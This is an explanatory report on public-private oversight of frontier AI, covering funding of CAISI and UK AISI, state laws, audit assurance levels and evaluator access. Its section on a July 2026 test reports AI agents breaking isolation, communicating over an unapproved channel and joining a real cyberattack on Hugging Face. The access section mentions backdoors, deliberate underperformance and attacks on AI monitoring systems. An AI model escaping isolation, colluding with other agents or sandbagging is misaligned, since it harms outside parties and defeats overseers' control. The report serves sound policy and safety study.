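# Public-private oversight platforms for frontier AI: access, evaluation and funding

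## What a public-private oversight platform is

A public-private oversight platform for frontier AI is a standing arrangement through which AI companies, governments and large businesses share the work and the cost of testing the most capable AI models. Which models count as "frontier" changes as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. Lawmakers prefer proxies that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, or the revenue or spending of the company that trains it.

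The term "public-private oversight platform" covers a family of proposals. Some specify who should run the tests, while others design taxes or financial instruments to make companies bear the risks they create. No published blueprint appears to combine all of these parts, but a few of them already exist. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that these tests revealed safety problems which the developers then fixed. A platform would make this cooperation permanent, include more participants and provide steady funding.

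### The parties and what each brings

Developers, the companies that train frontier models, have the models, the engineers who built them and the internal records of training and testing. But they are poor judges of their own work. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer competes on capability and speed while also deciding whether its system is too risky to release, and that safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Even a careful developer may fail to foresee how outsiders will use its product.

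Governments have the legal authority to compel a company to submit to a test, block a release or punish a false statement. A private body can do these things only if a government delegates the power or the company agrees by contract. Government intelligence services also have classified knowledge of what hostile states and terrorist groups are attempting, and an evaluator needs some of that knowledge to tell whether a model's help with, say, a pathogen would make any practical difference. Governments find it harder to hire technical staff and act quickly, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want private auditors alongside public ones.

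Large businesses take part as buyers and insurers of AI. A bank or a hospital group has data from its own sector, such as records of fraud attempts or medical errors, which evaluators could use to test a model under realistic conditions. If enough large customers refuse to buy untested models, testing also becomes a condition of sale without any new law. In return, Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible shared audit would save each firm from having to investigate a model itself, and would give insurers the standardised data they need to price AI risks, which some insurers now exclude from cover.

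Of the three parties, businesses have the least settled place in the literature. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) names developers, independent evaluators and governments as the core groups. It also describes a scheme from Scale AI, a data and testing company, which adds enterprises that deploy AI as a separate group. Evaluators, which run the tests, can be public agencies, non-profits or commercial firms, so a platform may place them inside or outside government.

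### Access, findings and money

A public-private oversight platform uses access to AI models and companies to produce findings about them, and funding pays for both the access and the findings. Access means the permission and technical means to examine a model or a company. It ranges from using the same product as any customer to studying the model's internal workings and training records and interviewing staff. Findings go to whoever can act on them, including developers that can repair a fault, regulators that can delay a release, and customers that can buy elsewhere. These recipients don't all need the same detail. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary. Funding covers evaluators' salaries and computing time, secure facilities, and the hours a developer's engineers spend helping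 outsiders.

These flows affect one another. An evaluator without deep access can report only on what the company chose to show, and one that depends on the developer's fees may hesitate to report bad news. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) addresses all three flows together. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and draw on fees from companies that opt in. Developers would still help to pay for audits but would no longer choose their auditors.

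An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a set of tasks might measure whether a model can break into a practice computer network. An audit is broader than a test of a single model because it checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. An auditor might read access logs and interview staff to confirm that only a handful of employees can copy a model's files. Usage varies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues write "risk evaluations" for what some other authors call audits of AI systems.

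An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who don't carry it out. If a criminal uses a poorly safeguarded model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss and the developer very little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues apply this reasoning to countries, since a state that relaxes its rules can keep much of the economic gain from AI while the possible harm spreads across the world. Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees, as when an evaluator softens a failing grade because the developer might hire a different evaluator next year. Financial regulators have long dealt with capture, and Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from their experience that industry bodies can play a narrow role in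 AI but cannot replace public oversight.

### Four separate jobs

Proposals often give one body four separable jobs: writing standards, building shared test tools, running evaluations and enforcing the result. Other fields split these jobs among different organisations, several of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues survey. The World Wide Web Consortium writes and publishes technical standards for the web. The Global Earthquake Model builds tools, supplying governments and companies with data, open-source models and software for assessing risk. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, employs its own auditors to examine the aviation systems of member countries. Enforcement requires the power to impose consequences, such as refusing permission to release a model that has failed its tests.

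Keeping the jobs apart matters because the same participant can be useful in one and harmful in another. Developers have knowledge that the writers of a standard need, and a standard written without them may be unworkable. But developers have a conflict of interest if they also sit on the panel that grades their models. This is less of a problem with a shared test tool, since rivals can all use it and debate its faults openly.

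Actual plans do not fit neatly into these categories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is intended to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors, according to 李's Chinese-language news report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of that testing, and the two bodies had not yet agreed how to divide the work.

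### The 2023 consortium proposal

Gruetzemacher and colleagues produced an early, detailed design for the testing side of a platform. They described a small, close-knit field. In September 2023 they listed six outside evaluators and judged that only one, the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, had a strong record of objective research. The others that tested frontier systems had strong ties to the laboratories that built them.

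Adding more evaluators would not solve this problem alone. Suppose a law required every developer to obtain approval from an accredited evaluator before release. Any accredited evaluator's approval would meet the requirement, so the least demanding evaluators would attract the most customers. And if nobody divided the work among them, half of the evaluators might test models for deception while none examined whether AI was concentrating power in a few hands.

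The proposed remedy was an international consortium that would act as a go-between for evaluators, developers and governments, set standards quickly, and advise regulators, partly by certifying which evaluators were competent. Under the proposal, a developer applies to the consortium before training a model, and the consortium classifies the planned system by computing power and other factors. If the system is at the edge of known capability, testers red-team it continuously during training, which means they keep trying to provoke harmful behaviour. If they find a dangerous new ability, the consortium tells other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers share newly discovered software flaws. It then coordinates a response, possibly a joint pause in training or deployment, and incorporates the discovery into the next set of standards.

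Powerful systems that are no longer at the frontier, which the paper calls "fringe" systems, are tested as strictly as frontier systems but without the open-ended search for surprises. Frontier systems become fringe systems when more advanced ones overtake them. The division is meant to save scarce experts for the models that nobody yet understands.

The consortium would also stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Several evaluators would examine each frontier system, each assessing the kind of risk it was accredited for and writing a report that recommended approval or rejection. By fixing prices, the consortium could steer evaluators towards neglected risks. A cap on the number of certificates for each kind of risk would be intended to make evaluators compete for a place by being rigorous.

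Parts of this proposal are weak, as the authors partly concede. Price fixing would need a mandate, and possibly an exception from US antitrust law. The authors considered hiding evaluators' identities from developers, so that evaluators would not lose future work over a harsh verdict, but doubted that evaluators could stay anonymous in a field where most people know each other. The cap on certificates would favour established evaluators, and in 2023 most of those had the ties to developers that worried the authors.

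The larger gaps concern funding and enforcement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list four ways to fund the consortium: fees from developers, government subsidies, a mix of the two, and the model used by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states contribute according to national income but have one vote each. They do not choose among these options, and they warn that a government could sway the consortium's decisions by threatening to cut its funding. They also do not say what would make a developer comply. The design rests on argument and analogies with other industries, so it is better evidence of what a testing body would need to do than of whether one would work.

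### Taxes, bonds and the industry bodies of 2026

Other work on frontier AI has focused on cost. In the hackathon report *Data Taxation: A Proposal for Slowing Down AGI Progress*, Sammet and Wale (2023) proposed a tax on training that rises with model size and the amount of data. They aimed to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-like abilities, and suggested spending the revenue on social programmes or safety research. The two main forms of bond are assurance bonds, in which a company puts up money in advance and forfeits it if it breaks a stated condition, and catastrophe bonds, in which investors earn extra interest but lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs.

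Most proposals for bonds and data taxes have been separate from proposals for evaluation schemes. The consortium paper includes neither among its funding options, and the Federation of American Scientists' proposal relies on fees. Using a data tax to pay for testing therefore needs its own defence, especially because a tax that discourages large training runs also reduces the income of any body that depends on it.

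In July 2026 the US government was considering the idea of an industry-funded tester. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described administration plans for an independent regulator with industry input, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices US securities brokers under government supervision. By September, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies were going ahead without government oversight, at least for the time being, and hoped to launch their authority by the end of the year or early in 2027.

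Agreements between governments and companies have so far committed companies to less than a platform would. Six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which the companies promise to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that enforcement remained unclear. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that six companies that had signed an accord with the Trump administration agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. If each company selects and pays its own auditor, this will be the kind of developer-pays arrangement that the 2023 consortium was meant to replace.

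### Partnerships that build AI

"Public-private partnership" can also mean a joint project to build AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership led by the United States and its allies that would carry out frontier training runs. He proposes it alongside three institutions that would restrain or monitor developers: domestic regulation, an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreement under which only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced AI chips.

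Belfield's case for a shared project rests largely on cost. He estimates that by 2030 a training run could use ten thousand times as much computation as GPT-4 did, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, after a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could afford that. The options would then be projects led by large technology companies, national projects or a shared project, and he expects the shared project to be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse. He acknowledges that the argument weakens if extra computing power stops producing better models, or if developers find ways to train them with less of it.

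His scheme keeps oversight separate from the joint project. Companies would notify the government before a large training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might eventually withhold permission to deploy a model until independent tests satisfied them. There is good reason for the separation, since a government that had put billions into a model would have its own motives for wanting it to pass.

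## Why present oversight of frontier AI is considered weak

Critics of present oversight argue that the public testing bodies are too small, that nobody has to act on their findings, that the law requires little of developers, that companies write their own safety standards, and that competition rewards companies for spending too little on safety. A remedy for one complaint may not address the others. For example, a bigger budget would let CAISI test more models, but it would not require a company to delay a release.

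### Money and staff

CAISI is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards laboratory. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund.

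Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Based on the $15 million figure for CAISI, UK AISI's funding would be nearly $90 million a year. The gap matters mainly because testers are expensive. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people with the necessary skills can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted enough money to bring them into government for limited "tours of duty". CAISI already has some strong staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, but it has too few.

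Support for a larger budget extends beyond AI safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy organisation, wrote to congressional appropriators in April with more than 20 co-signatories, including universities, the software company Workday and a software trade association. They asked for more money for NIST and CAISI, arguing that better measurement would build public trust and keep American companies competitive. They did not estimate how much CAISI needed.

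A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The House Science Committee approved the bill, H.R. 9363, unanimously in June. Obernolte himself called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI required, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The $100 million figure is therefore a rough estimate, though it would put CAISI's funding about level with that of its British counterpart.

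Congress has not settled the fiscal 2027 appropriation. The administration asked for an increase from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026) gives the requested total as $27 million, apparently because it leaves out about $0.9 million of general adjustments. The request would also fund 34 new AI posts, but it would cut NIST's overall budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added the year before.

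The House Appropriations Committee (2026) was less generous. It recommended up to $15 million for CAISI and told NIST to use part of it for grants on the security and location tracking of AI chips, which would leave less for testing models. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for CAISI.

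Congress had passed no regular spending bill when the fiscal year began on October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, 2026, and negotiators had still not agreed on science funding in November, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's funding, which is about $10 million for CAISI.

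### Authority to act on findings

CAISI examines American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Neither federal agencies nor the companies are legally required to act on its findings, and events in 2026 showed how little influence those findings could have.

In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in these decisions. It appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. The Commerce Department formally decided to block the Anthropic models, but in practice the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie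 Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

The administration had already weakened CAISI's position that spring. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began leading the centre. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The account of who influenced whom is less certain than these actions, because Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources for CAISI's current role.

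The US government has shown that it has power over frontier models by blocking two and delaying a third. But no rule connected these decisions to test results, so a developer could not look up which findings would lead to a restriction or what it would have to fix to have the restriction lifted. The ban on publication made this worse, because outsiders could not compare the government's decisions with the evidence from its own testers.

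UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, but according to Transformer it has more influence across its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These connections give ministers regular access to its findings, although a future government could still ignore them.

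Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but H.R. 9363 would not by itself give CAISI power over developers. In a June draft of the bill, the House Science Committee (2026) directed CAISI to set up a process for companies to enter voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a broader bill that would make frontier developers hire a licensed auditor but would not make them follow the auditor's recommendations.

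Another problem is that CAISI sits within the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth. Gates and Szakal describe the proposed expansion of CAISI as a way to speed up innovation and secure American dominance in the AI market, but they also want it to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. A finding that delayed a leading American model would help protect against those threats but work against the economic goals. Some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Department of War, and H.R. 9363 calls for a study of moving it out of NIST.

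### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, places some firm duties on developers. As enacted, its main provisions apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

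New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

These laws penalize developers for hiding an accident or misdescribing their safety work. But neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so a company can comply fully and still release one that outside testers would have rejected.

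In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies promised to hire external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that chose a lenient auditor would face criticism but no legal penalty.

Most of Congress's recent work on AI has also relied on companies' consent. Alongside H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee approved bills for a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems and voluntary resources to help companies document their models. The November elections may change this, since Democrats will control both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than it is. The roundup also describes a plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for mandatory incident reporting and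 government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

### Standards that companies write for themselves

In a safety framework, a company usually sets out which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. California can punish a company for breaking its framework, but the company decides most of what the framework contains.

A law that enforces developers' published promises without setting a minimum can reward vague ones. For example, one developer might state that it will not release any model that substantially helps a novice to make a biological weapon, while a competitor promises only to "consider additional safeguards" in that situation. An investigator could check whether the first developer kept its promise, and a court could find that it had not, but the competitor has taken on almost no legal risk. Lawyers in both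 companies therefore have a reason to prefer the weaker wording.

Publishing the frameworks puts some pressure on companies to avoid weak ones, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare them, and a conspicuously weak framework may embarrass the company that wrote it. Developers also know their systems better than legislators do, and they can revise a document faster than Congress can amend a statute. These are good reasons to let companies draft detailed procedures, but weaker reasons to let each company decide how much risk the public should accept.

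A public body could supply the common standard that separate frameworks lack. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as evidence that the agency can produce tools that organisations widely adopt, though wide adoption doesn't show how strictly they apply it. The House Appropriations Committee wants NIST to write further guidance on validating AI models, controlling access to data and monitoring systems continuously. It wants this guidance to be voluntary too, and describes voluntary consensus as the cornerstone of the American approach to standards. Auditors could measure companies against the guidance, but companies would have to meet it only if a law, an insurer or a large customer required them to.

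### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

The economic argument for oversight, that a developer pays for only part of the harm it causes, can be put in a short model. Let x be the amount a developer spends on safety, p(x) the probability of a serious accident after that spending, and H the total harm if the accident happens. Society as a whole does best when the developer chooses x to minimise

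x + p(x)H.

If the developer expects to bear only a share s of the harm, it will instead minimise

x + s·p(x)H.

More safety spending lowers p(x), but each extra dollar usually lowers it by less than the last. When s is below one, the developer counts only part of the benefit, so it stops spending earlier than society would want.

Suppose a testing programme costs $20 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 6 percent to 2 percent. The expected harm falls by $40 million, so the programme is worth twice its cost. A developer that would bear a quarter of the harm expects to save only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to go ahead. The programme would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least half of the harm.

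Competition can widen the gap. If testing delays a release by a month and the developer loses $30 million in profit to a rival, the programme's cost to the developer rises to $50 million. That is more than the $40 million it would save even if it expected to pay for the whole accident. Most of the lost profit goes to the rival, so it is not a loss to society. A rule requiring both companies to test before release would remove much of this cost, which is one reason a developer might welcome a requirement it would not adopt alone.

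The model shows the direction of the problem, but its numbers are invented and the real value of s is hard to estimate. A developer that causes a disaster may lose customers and staff as well as lawsuits, which raises the share of the harm it bears. It also has strong commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy its customers. The incentive to prevent harm is weakest when the victim is not a customer. Developers do spend money on safety, and the argument implies only that they will spend less than they would if they bore all of the harm.

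### A test that reached a real company

During a safety test in July 2026, an OpenAI model carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. At a hearing the week OpenAI disclosed the attack, Obernolte cited it as a sign of how urgent CAISI's work had become, FedScoop reported.

The attack happened during an evaluation of cyber abilities, according to an investigation published in August by METR, a non-profit AI evaluator. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents, copies of a model that can use software and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR found that they communicated through an unapproved channel and that about 700 joined the attack.

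Detection failed as well as isolation. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to its August incident report, OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A working system for monitoring tests should have alerted OpenAI before Hugging Face discovered the attack.

OpenAI's evaluation revealed dangerous behaviour, as evaluations are meant to. But a test of hacking ability should use practice targets, and Hugging Face had to deal with a real intrusion. The case also fits the economic argument, since some of the harm from OpenAI's mistake fell on an outside company.

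The incident supports stricter rules for how developers run dangerous tests, such as an outside check of the isolation before testing begins. Neither the California nor the New York law requires such a check, and their reporting duties apply only after something has gone wrong. The incident also complicates the case for more testing. If CAISI or a private evaluator ran similar tests, it would face the same danger and need its own secure facilities and constant monitoring, which would further strain a $10 million budget.

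### The case for lighter oversight

Officials who resist binding rules generally accept that governments should study frontier models, but they disagree about what a body such as CAISI is for. In January 2026, Kratsios argued that it should concentrate on technical standards because good standards would help AI spread across many industries, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. On this view, a hospital unsure about buying an AI system needs a reliable way to measure the system's performance more than it needs a federal agency that can block its release. By July he was also asking for resources to test and evaluate models, so setting standards and testing models are compatible aims in practice.

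Some companies and officials fear that mandatory approval would slow useful products. Delaying a model that helps doctors or programmers by a month does real harm, even if nobody can identify the people who would have benefited. The June restrictions strengthen the case against mandatory approval. If political advisers can override technical staff, a formal power to block models might be used to reward some companies and punish others. Clear criteria and published reasons would reduce that danger, but the administration did the opposite when it stopped CAISI from publishing.

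Binding rules can also protect established companies. A $5 million audit is a minor expense for a developer with billions in revenue but a serious one for a start-up, and large companies can afford lobbyists who help write the rules. Revenue thresholds such as California's avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties, but they would also exempt a small company that trains a highly capable model.

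The voluntary approach has found real faults, which is the best evidence for it. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered. Neither company was legally required to let the British government look for them. The same documents list none from CAISI, which may be because it has a smaller staff or because some of its work is classified.

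Voluntary testing works well when a developer wants to know about a fault and can fix it cheaply. UK AISI's results are much weaker evidence of what would happen if it found a problem that the developer could solve only by cancelling a profitable release. The developer would still control that decision, and could also decide how much access to give the testers next time.

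## How evaluators get access to models and company records

An evaluator can vouch only for what it could examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply the evaluator can probe a model, what the company tells it about the model, and how much time it gets. More of one does not fully make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator with only a few days to review thousands of pages of training records will get little out of them.

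### What an evaluator can see at each depth

Anyone can check whether developers' published safety frameworks and model reports cover what the law requires and whether they contradict one another, but not whether their claims are true. For example, a report might state that a model gave novices no useful help with a biological weapon without giving the number of attempts the testers made.

Confidential documents allow a closer review. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so METR (2026) could comment on the redactions as well as the argument. After reading the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its model, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of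 its sample size and how it framed its questions. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but the reviewer still has to trust much of what the company writes about its own tests.

An evaluator with a customer account can test the product through a form of black-box access, sending prompts and reading the answers without seeing how the model produced them. If the product gives out dangerous instructions, the evaluator has found a real fault. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or a filter may have blocked the answer. Testing a finished product also comes too late to influence its release.

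Developers can make refusals easier to interpret by giving evaluators a version of the model without safeguards. A "helpful-only" model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also switch off its classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Testing this version gives evaluators a better idea of what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. Comparing it with the finished product shows how much the safeguards achieve. Some evaluators also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can help them tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is deliberately underperforming.

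Black-box tests can miss rare behaviour even with the safeguards off. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator that asks 1,000 times has a chance of 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent, of never seeing it. If customers asked the same question a million times, the answer would appear about 100 times. Grey-box access, which opens up part of the model's internal workings, can help here. One form of it gives the evaluator log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each word or word fragment. Multiplying the probabilities of the fragments gives the probability of the whole answer:

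P(answer) = p(first fragment) × p(second, given the first) × p(third, given the first two) × ...

The evaluator can therefore calculate the chance of that answer without waiting for it to appear. But the calculation covers only the wording the evaluator checked, and the model could express the same information in many other ways.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model a little further on their own examples. This may bring out abilities that safety training suppressed, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

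White-box access lets evaluators inspect the whole model, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. This is particularly useful against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger would probably never type it. Charnock and colleagues think some backdoors would be very hard to find through questions alone, even for an evaluator with the full training data. Researchers with white-box access can instead search the activations for patterns associated with behaviour such as lying. These patterns are still indirect evidence, since a pattern that accompanies lies in the researchers' examples may not do so elsewhere.

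None of these methods shows how a company uses its models internally. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can accurately assess a company's best-known product and still miss a riskier internal tool with wider permissions. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from agents that OpenAI was running for its own tests. To find such problems, evaluators need to interview staff and see records of training runs, internal deployments and past incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

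Company records also take a long time to read. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

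Even with deep access, evaluators may not be able to predict from a test how a model will behave outside it. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results are informative beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They also give rough cost estimates.

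| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take unusual skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; incident records; interviews in several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
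| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of all models; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring systems or the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

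An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. That result comes from one search of one system and provides little evidence about the rest of the company, whose statements the auditor has largely taken on trust.

At AAL-2, the auditor can repeat a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that the company followed its release procedure, and check that the model it examined is the one customers use. This would catch sloppy work or a company that published only its best results. An AAL-3 auditor could also state that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size, because the auditor would have tracked how the company used its computers. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company is trying to deceive them, as might be needed for an AI safety agreement between the United States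 and China, under which neither government would trust the other's claims.

In January 2026 the authors recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. The levels draw on financial auditing and arms control. No one yet knows how many more faults each higher level would catch in practice. A real audit may not fit any single level, because a company might allow interviews across departments but refuse access to a model's internals. Readers would then learn less from the level alone than from a list of what the auditor saw.

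### Voluntary agreements for each release

Most access so far has come through voluntary agreements. A developer and an evaluator sign a confidentiality contract, the developer gives the evaluator an account to use an unreleased model, and the evaluator tests it for an agreed period. The two sides then settle what to publish. OpenAI says it began letting outsiders test early versions of its models with GPT-4. For GPT-5, its outside testers looked at hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other subjects.

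These agreements can help evaluators find security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and used that access to learn how the system was structured. CAISI later found two flaws in the released product, which it first thought attackers could not exploit. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

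Evaluators often have to stop early. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time a team can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat tests that went wrong. Neither CAISI nor private evaluators have the authority to demand more time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading developers, says that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This principle is sensible, but it lets the company being evaluated decide when and how deeply it is assessed.

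### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to host independent evaluators inside the company. These "embedded" evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and could follow a model through its training, instead of receiving it shortly before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. METR's *Updates* page describes a three-week exercise, published in March, in which a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical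 staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

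Anthropic has gone further since the pledges. In October it said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

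Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. The company is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Anthropic has also named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, a kind of tie other evaluators have argued against in an open letter.

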